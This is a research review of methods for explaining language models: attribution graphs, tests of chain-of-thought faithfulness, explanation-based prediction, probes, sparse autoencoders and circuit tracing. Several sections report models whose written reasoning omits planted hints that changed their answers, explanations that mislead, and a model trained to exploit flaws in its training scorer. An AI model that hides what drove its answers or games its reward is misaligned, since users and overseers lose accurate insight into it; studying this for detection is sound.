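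Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, follow the influence through the intermediate sentences. Their method, CAGE, applies an existing attribution method to every sentence the model writes and scores the earlier written sentences as well as the prompt. It sets negative scores to zero and scales the rest so that the scores for each written sentence add up to 1. For the pens, the results might be:

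| Written sentence | Boxes of 12 | Buys 3 boxes | Gives away 6 | "3 boxes hold 36 pens" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 boxes hold 36 pens" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | |
| "36 minus 6 leaves 30" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The last sentence takes 0.6 of its influence from the first written one, which took half of its own from each sentence about boxes. Each of those therefore gets 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, the 6 pens keep their 0.4, and the total is 1. In general, if $A$ is the table of direct influences, the total influences are

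$$Y=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix. The term $A$ covers direct influence, $A^2$ covers influence through one intermediate sentence, and so on. The sum is finite because a sentence can only depend on earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz tested this on Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They inserted irrelevant sentences into school maths problems and measured the proportion of relevant sentences that got between half and one and a half times an equal share of the influence. When the underlying method replaced sentences one at a time, CAGE raised this proportion from about 0.19–0.26 to 0.42–0.44, depending on the model. With integrated gradients, CAGE changed the proportion much less, and slightly lowered it on two of the four models. In deletion tests on these problems and two other datasets, CAGE beat the direct scores in all 80 comparisons in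 their main results.

More than half of the relevant sentences still fell outside the expected range in that first example, though sentences can all be necessary without having equal influence. Setting negative scores to zero also discards evidence that a sentence counted against the answer. Because the scores over the prompt must add up to 1, CAGE leaves no share for what the model remembers. If a reasoning step uses a fact from training, the credit goes to whatever words prompted the model to recall it. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction for tracing influence, not a direct reading of the internal computation.

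It does show that token scores can be applied to a multi-step answer. Each written step is part of the input for every later token, so it can be scored too.

### Reasoning before the answer, justification after it

The reviews' preferred alternative is to have the model explain itself. Atakishiyev and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether a model's output is faithful to the reasoning it presents. A chain of thought comes before the answer and is part of the input when the model computes it, so the steps may affect the answer. A justification that the model writes afterwards can't have affected the answer. It could still be accurate, but only if the model somehow has access to what did affect the answer.

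Even a chain of thought that affects the answer can fall short as an explanation. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates faithful reasoning, which reflects the intermediate information a model relied on, from valid reasoning, which is correct, so a model might faithfully write out a mistake. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found, using synthetic maths problems, that reasoning text can also help a model without being a correct derivation. Training on clean reasoning helped models with longer problems, but they could still get the answer right while writing plausible steps that didn't fit the problem.

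The reasoning a model writes is sometimes not a plausible source of its answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), the model's number didn't follow from its visible reasoning in 434 of 697 wrong answers to counting tasks. Some providers also show users only a summary of the reasoning, and the summary can leave out information.

### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

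Researchers can test whether an answer depends on the written steps by altering those steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. In the first test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

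In another test, a language model inserted a mistake into the reasoning and the original model continued from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. The inserted mistake changed the 24% to 20%, and the model then calculated 6%. This wasn't among the options, and the model chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%. Here the answer clearly depended on the written steps. This test ranked the eight tasks in nearly the same order as the first.

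Lanham and colleagues also checked whether the steps help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Replacing the steps with dots gave the model as many tokens to process, but accuracy was no better than with no reasoning. Rewording the steps made almost no difference to accuracy, so the benefit probably didn't come from information hidden in the phrasing. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) found that answers depend more on the written reasoning when the model first splits the question into subquestions.

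Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that these results bear on only part of faithfulness. The steps a model writes may describe its computation accurately even if it would have given the same answer without them. When the answer does depend on the steps, they may still leave out something else that influenced it.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, looked more closely at why tasks differ. They took questions that a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. The continuations followed the altered step to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on the three sets fell in the same order, from 86.5% to 57.9%.

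The kind of alteration varied between the sets, so Jia and Mu also compared the same kind of alteration across sets. Altered numbers led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on the school problems and 64.5% on harder arithmetic. This supports one of the main arguments in favour of chains of thought, that a model can't easily leave out steps it needs. The written working may not affect the answer if the model can do a sum in one go, but otherwise the model has to use it for intermediate results.

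However, following a false step doesn't always mean that the model needed the steps. Among the subjects in the exam questions, the rate was highest for "global facts", at 53.7%. A model that is unsure of a fact may accept a false claim about it. A low rate is ambiguous too, because the model may either ignore the false step or correct it, and only the first suggests that the reasoning is irrelevant. Jia and Mu used a language model to tell these two cases apart. Depending on its instructions, it classified between 4% and 89% of the continuations that avoided a wrong answer as ignoring the false step.

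### Influences that the reasoning leaves out

In a different kind of test, researchers plant a reason and check whether the model mentions it, much as Bastings and colleagues planted tokens to test word scores. Turpin and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023, the experiment in which the right answer in every example was "(A)". *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes another version, in which a suggested answer from a supposed expert influenced the models, and their reasoning didn't mention that either.

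In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which get extra training in working through problems at length. They added one of six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, such as an expert's opinion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models without such training do even worse, rarely mentioning such cues.

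Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged between 39.7% and 89.9% of the hints that had changed their answers. The rate also depends on what counts as an acknowledgement. In earlier work, Young applied three grading methods to the same cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

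Where one looks matters even more. In a keyword count, acknowledgements of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most things. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

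Word scores would do better here. The researchers selected only cases in which removing the hint changes the answer, so leave-one-out, with the hint scored as one unit, would give the hint a high score even where the chain of thought never mentions it. Word scores supposedly lose their meaning on reasoning models, but they can reveal an influence that the written reasoning omits, provided that someone thinks to score the right part of the prompt.

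### Predicting the model from its explanations

Planted hints can reveal that an explanation omits an influence, but they don't measure how much a typical explanation gets right. An explanation that omits one influence may still be informative about others. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, therefore tested whether people can use an explanation to predict how the model will answer related questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, it should also say that penguins can fly. If it does, a reader who relied on the explanation will have predicted the model correctly, even though its answer about penguins is wrong.

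Chen and colleagues had language models write related questions, and people inferred from each explanation how the model would answer them. On yes-or-no questions that require several facts, these predictions matched the model's real answers about 77% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, compared with about 50% for guessing. In one failure, GPT-4 said it was hard to find a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork, and then denied that it was hard to find pork belly there.

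Chains of thought were no better than justifications written afterwards. People's ratings of an explanation's quality were also almost unrelated to how well it predicted the model, with a correlation of about 0.02. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more faithful.

The 2023 test didn't show how well people could have predicted the answers without an explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured this too. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for instance, a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

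$$\text{gain}=\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, for example, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%. The 18 models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, had gains of 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation helped more than an explanation from another model that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about the particular model, beyond sensible remarks about the patient.

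However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the men and women swapped places, it swerved into the men. Explanations can be informative on average but badly misleading in a particular case, and readers can't tell from the text which ones are misleading.

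Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, used a similar test to compare self-written explanations directly with attribution scores. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions about a Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 mini then predicted their answers to a second question about the same passage. The explanations changed its accuracy as follows, depending on the model:

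| Explanation of the first answer | Change in correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The word with the highest attribution score | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| The sentence with the highest attribution score | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| A justification written after the answer | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| A chain of thought | +18.4 to +24.0 |

A single word was useless, which seems to count against token scores, although a full heat map would show much more than one word. Sentence scores did much better than the models' own justifications. The chain of thought did best, unlike what Chen and colleagues had found on other tasks.

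But some of its advantage has little to do with explaining the model. When Hong and Roth used a Llama model's chain of thought to predict the other two models' answers, accuracy still rose by 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 points for Llama's own answers. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage. In one of their examples, the chain of thought discusses what the second question asks about.

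### Whether faithfulness rises or falls with size

Lanham and colleagues also found that smaller models can reason more faithfully than larger ones, which is the best-known finding on size. They measured how often models of different sizes changed their answers when they had to answer without written reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On six, it also changed its answer more often than even smaller models, which gained little from writing out steps. In a separate experiment with addition, larger models depended less on their written steps, and every model depended on them more when there were more numbers to add.

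Later studies mostly ask other questions, and they don't agree on a direction:

| Study | Measure | Effect of greater size |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Answers that change without the reasoning | Fewer from 13 to 175 billion parameters, on seven of eight tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | Correct predictions from an explanation | GPT-4 about 6 points above GPT-3.5 |
| Young | Hints that the model acknowledges | Less important than training and model family |
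| Mayne and colleagues | Improvement in predictions | Rises within the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with no clear trend among closed models |

The strongest effect in favour of larger models comes from Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They asked ten models, from 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters, to classify a text and then change it as little as possible so that their own label would flip. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. But success partly measures skill at editing. Replacing "dull" with "superb" will flip the label given by any competent sentiment classifier, including the model itself, whether or not "dull" was the reason for the first label.

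In a variation of that experiment, the models first had to name the key words behind their label and then edit those words. This extra step made the explanations more plausible, because the edits were closer to the words that people had marked, but less faithful, because the edits flipped the label less often.

Much of the apparent conflict disappears once we separate how much a model needs its written steps from how well it describes its own behaviour. A larger model can work out more without writing out steps, so on a fixed set of easy questions its written steps matter less. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that larger models depended less on the last part of their reasoning, although they were more sensitive to earlier steps. Very small models may be too weak to describe what they do. Mayne and colleagues suspect this is why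 size improves self-description only up to a modest level of ability.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports evidence from inside the models that the intermediate steps in an arithmetic experiment made a causal difference only in the larger ones. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing texts is not enough, and that researchers have to intervene on the concepts a model uses internally.

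Lanham and colleagues suggest choosing a less capable model when faithful reasoning is important. That could make sense for tasks the smaller model does nearly as well. On harder tasks, Jia and Mu's results suggest that a capable model may depend on its written steps anyway, although they tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A small model's steps might be just as faithful on those tasks, but they would more often explain a wrong answer.

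## Explaining the computation inside the model

Some steps in a model's computation appear in neither the prompt nor the output. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model may immediately output "Austin". Word scores would probably highlight "capital" and "Dallas", and there is no chain of thought to read. The model may have first identified the state as Texas, or it may have memorised that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin". To find out which, researchers have to examine the numbers the model computes between input and output.

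### From probes to circuits

The simplest tool is a probe. To test whether a model represents Texas, a researcher runs it on some texts that involve Texas and some that don't, and saves the last token's vector at some layer. The researcher then trains a small classifier, often logistic regression, to predict from the vector whether the text involves Texas. If the classifier succeeds on new texts, the vectors contain that information. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that this doesn't show that the model uses it. A probe might find "Texas" in the vector for "Dallas" even if the model's answer came from a memorised link.

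Researchers can use a concept vector to test whether a direction in a model's internal vectors affects its output. A common method is to average the model's vectors for texts that express a concept, such as Texas, and subtract the average for texts that don't. Researchers then add the difference to the model's vectors while it runs. If the model starts writing about Texas, that direction influences its output. The direction's label may still be wrong, because the two sets of texts can differ in several ways. For example, earlier researchers found a direction that controls whether chatbots refuse a request. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, suggest that it may represent harm in general instead of refusal.

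Both tools need someone to choose the concept first. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a list of candidate features from the model's vectors. It is useful because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, probably because models represent more concepts than they have neurons. The autoencoder approximates each vector $h$ as

$$\hat h=Wa+b$$

where each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature, $a$ says how active each feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training penalises both the gap between $h$ and $\hat h$ and the use of many features at once, so nearly all the numbers in $a$ are zero. Researchers name each feature after the texts that activate it most.

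Those names are guesses. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a similar tool and at first thought a feature represented sums that end in 5, when it actually represented adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. Features can also be narrower than the concept people have in mind. The same researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Even an accurately named feature may help reconstruct a vector without affecting the answer.

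Activation patching tests whether a part of the model affects its answer. The researcher runs the model on the Dallas prompt and on the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", then copies one internal vector from the Oakland run into the Dallas run. If the answer changes from "Austin" to "Sacramento", that vector carries information that distinguishes the two answers. Patching can miss whatever the prompts have in common. Both prompts call for a capital, so the part of the network that handles "capital" could look irrelevant.

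A circuit is a pathway of connected parts inside the model. Rai and colleagues describe a circuit of two attention heads that helps the model continue repeated text. In "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", the model splits "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". The first head records at "urs" that the previous token was "D". At the final "D", the second head uses that record to locate "urs" and make it more likely as the next token. Interventions can show that a pathway like this contributes to the output, but other pathways may contribute too.

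### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas sentence through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They built what they call an attribution graph:

1. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to imitate what the model's feed-forward networks compute. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones.
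2. They ran the prompt and kept the attention weights fixed at the values from the original model. "Error nodes" made up for whatever the features failed to reproduce, so the output on this prompt was exactly the same.
3. They calculated how much each active feature contributes to each later one, $A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$. Here $a_s$ is the activity of the earlier feature and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the later one.
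4. They removed the parts with little influence on the answer. According to Ameisen and colleagues, this typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.
5. They grouped related features by hand, for instance all those about Texas.

In the finished graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate features that promote naming a capital. Together, the "Texas" and capital-naming features promote "Austin". "Dallas" also connects directly to "Austin", so the model seems to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

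The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the researchers tested the graph on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened, the capital-naming features hardly changed, and the model gave other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model gave words that weren't capitals. They then took the "California" features from the Oakland prompt and activated them in the Dallas run while suppressing "Texas". The model answered "Sacramento" although the prompt still said "Dallas", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain.

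These interventions are fairly coarse. The researchers changed whole groups of features and pushed them below zero instead of switching them off. Ameisen and colleagues report that they typically tried several layers and used the one with the largest effect. The tests are therefore better evidence for the order of the steps than for the exact strength of each connection.

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes. Some failures occur because the method keeps attention fixed. For example, Haiku correctly picked option B, 1945, when asked to choose the year World War II ended. The graph traced "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which doesn't explain how the model recognised the right year. Another failure involved a garbled request for password-stealing software, where almost all the nodes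 on the garbled words were error nodes.

Explaining a model's internal computation may be harder in larger models. For an 18-layer research model, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder had 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Haiku, they used three times as many features, but the error was 21.7% and 235 features were active per token. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to think that internal explanations avoid the problems of scale that the reviews raise about word scores.

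### Internal and global are different things

The Dallas graph explains one token after one prompt. It is as local as a set of word scores, even though everything in it is inside the model. Reviews often blur this. Atakishiyev and colleagues, who divide methods into local and mechanistic ones, even use the label "global/mechanistic" for an earlier review's account of whole models. But where researchers look and how many inputs their explanation covers are separate choices:

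| | One input | Many inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Word scores for one removed comment | Average score of "shot" over thousands of comments |
| Inside the model | The Dallas graph | A feature that researchers have tested on many prompts |

To generalise from one prompt to a model's behaviour, researchers need prompts that represent the behaviour, including ones that give untidy graphs. They also need a rule for when features in two graphs count as the same, and they need to test their hypothesis with interventions on prompts they didn't use to form it.

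In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model, 100 two-step questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Their automated method found a group of features for the middle step for 97 of the questions. Suppressing the group made the right answer less likely, and doubling its activity made it more likely, even where the model had originally been wrong. This is good evidence about Gemma and capitals, but not about Haiku or two-step questions in general.

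Ameisen and colleagues studied how Haiku adds all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. One route in the model works out the last digit while others estimate the size of the sum. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, which has the wrong last digit but is still about the right size. They could generalise about addition partly because they could check each feature on every sum in this range. For most other behaviour, they found the prompt-independent connections hard to interpret. Features that are never active together can have strong connections that have no effect in practice.

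Even prompts for the same task may not share a circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) returns to sentences like the one in which John gives Mary a drink. In GPT-2, the circuits depend heavily on the order of the names, and in Pythia, another family of open models, they depend heavily on small changes in wording. A task that seems to have one circuit may therefore have several. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), however, compares the circuits behind a concept across 100 prompts and finds that they share a core of features but differ outside it.

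An internal explanation can also be useful because it supports a claim about many inputs. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the software that scores chatbots' answers during training. One feature representing those flaws was active in all 100 short dialogues they tried, but in only one of the same texts without the dialogue format. In a dialogue about poetry, suppressing this and related features cut the probability of one flaw-exploiting habit from about 48% to 12%. Word scores for a single reply would be unlikely to reveal that the model has this goal in every conversation.

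### When simple probes do better

If sparse autoencoders find the concepts a model uses, their features should help with practical tasks. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They trained probes on the autoencoder features whose values differed most between yes and no examples, and compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the model's ordinary vectors.

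With plenty of data, adding the sparse features to the available methods slightly lowered average performance. The researchers had expected an advantage when examples were few, when one answer was rare or when some labels were wrong, but found none on average. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, the sparse features often did worse than plain logistic regression. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that promising early results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong simple method to compare with.

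Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, found something similar when they tried to detect harmful intent in unfamiliar kinds of prompts. Simple probes took little compute and worked better than sparse autoencoders, and the team decided to give basic research on the autoencoders a lower priority.

These results are strong evidence against using sparse features to detect something one can already name and label, but weaker evidence against using them to find things nobody thought to look for. Lindsey and colleagues argue that probes are fine for testing a hypothesis but that coming up with the hypothesis is often the hard part. The feature names can also help with debugging. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' probes was meant to detect the phrase "living room", but one of its eight features was about scientific equipment. Keeping only the most relevant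 feature slightly improved the probe on texts whose language the researchers had changed. But the researchers also found that simple methods could provide many of the same insights.

The dictionary of features may not be necessary for circuits. *ADAG* (2026), which presents a tool for describing attribution graphs, cites a finding that circuits of ordinary neurons are about as compact as circuits of autoencoder features. But neurons did clearly worse than learned features in Ameisen and colleagues' tests a year earlier, so the question is still open.

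### Labour and access

Reading one graph takes a trained researcher one to two hours, and testing it takes longer. Patel and colleagues automated the grouping of features with GPT-5 mini, which cost 3 to 6 cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 61 cents for a denser one. They compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. Given a description of a group, a language model picked out which of ten features belonged to it, and was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% for automatic groups of similar size.

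This measures whether a group is coherent, not whether it plays the role its name suggests. On arithmetic, the automatic labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. But automation makes wide searches practical. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia sentences, had a model pick ten for review, and found two of them interesting. In one, Gemma continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". Features about rivers were already active, although the text hadn't mentioned water, and further sampling gave "Fork of the Flathead River".

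Limited access is harder to solve with automation. Anthropic's researchers could trace Haiku because they had its weights, which its customers don't have. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software for open-weight models, and an overview on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, presents replications by researchers from five organisations. Each model also needs its own transcoder, at considerable initial cost, unless researchers settle for using the model's neurons. Without the weights, users of a closed model can get word scores for a few dollars, but they can't get an attribution graph unless the provider offers one.

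### Models built to be explained

Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, take a different approach and train a model whose last step people can read. Their Steerling-8B has a layer of concepts between the transformer and the output. An automated system provided the concepts by tagging millions of documents and merging the tags into more than 33,000 concepts. In simplified form, the score of an output token $y$ is

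$$\text{logit}_y=\sum_c a_c\,(e_c\cdot W_y)+r_y$$

Here $a_c$ is the activity of concept $c$, $e_c$ is its vector, $W_y$ is the vector for token $y$ in the output layer, and $r_y$ covers everything without a named concept. The contributions add up exactly because the model computes its output this way. A developer can also turn a concept up or down without retraining.

Steerling-8B's design also helps with word scores. The model was trained to fill in masked tokens, so masking a word gives it the kind of input it was trained on and avoids the unnatural text that deleting a word usually leaves.

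Madsen and colleagues trained models across a thousandfold range of compute and found that such constraints reduced capability by a small amount that stayed the same as scale increased, while their measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. These results are the best evidence so far that a larger language model doesn't have to be harder to explain.

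However, the equation covers only the last step. It gives the exact contribution of an active "Texas" concept to "Austin", but the layers below, which compute how active that concept is, are still an ordinary transformer. The accuracy of the concept names also depends on how well the automatic tags match what people mean. Finally, the approach can't explain a model that was already trained without it.

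### Whether small classifiers need this

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) combines sparse features with word scores for a small classifier. The classifier is ModernBERT, a recent encoder, fine-tuned to tell people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy controls using text generated from their clinical records. It was right 72% of the time.

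They trained a sparse autoencoder on the classifier's last layer, scored the features and carried those scores back to the input:

$$\Phi_k=\sum_i\psi_i\,\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial x_k}$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the importance of feature $i$, and the derivative measures how strongly the input value $x_k$ affects that feature's activity $a_i$. A second network, called an explanation optimiser, learned to combine the results of six attribution methods into one stable explanation.

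With sparse features, the optimiser's scores changed much less when the input changed slightly. On a measure where lower is better, the value for Alzheimer's patients fell from 5.05 to 1.62. The scores also became less concentrated on a few tokens. Sparse features barely affected the stability of integrated gradients and similar methods, so the gain depended largely on the optimiser, whose training objective included stability.

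Stable scores can still fail to reflect what the model relies on. Mamalakis and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.1 to assess the highest-scoring tokens. Without sparse features, the tokens mostly reflected artefacts such as instruction counts, and with them, they pointed to memory problems and other clinically sensible signs. The researchers count this as an improvement, but the classifier is wrong more than a quarter of the time and might be relying on artefacts. If so, the less sensible explanation would be the faithful one. A better test would be to change the instruction counts and see whether the diagnosis changes. The researchers leave evaluation with clinicians to future work.

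For many small classifiers, word scores probably capture most of what an internal explanation would add. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* finds that toxicity and sentiment depend on a few features that recur across prompts and are tied to particular words, while features for reasoning are more spread out. If the word "superb" makes a classifier label a review positive, a developer learns little from finding a feature for that word that its score didn't already show.

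An internal explanation adds more to word scores when two different computations could produce the same scores. A classifier that gets the dog and cat example wrong might ignore word order, or it might represent who chased whom but not use this to choose the label. A probe trained to identify which animal did the chasing would succeed only in the second case, and the two faults need different fixes.

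The other promising use is removing an unwanted concept that many words express. Kantamneni and colleagues cite earlier work that used circuits of sparse features to find and remove bias from classifiers, but they note that it studied only one example in detail. Word scores can understate the role of gender when "she", "her" and a first name make each other redundant. Suppressing an internal feature that responds to all three would show how much the classifier relies on gender. A developer who already suspects that it does can swap the names and pronouns instead, which is easier and doesn't require looking inside the model.
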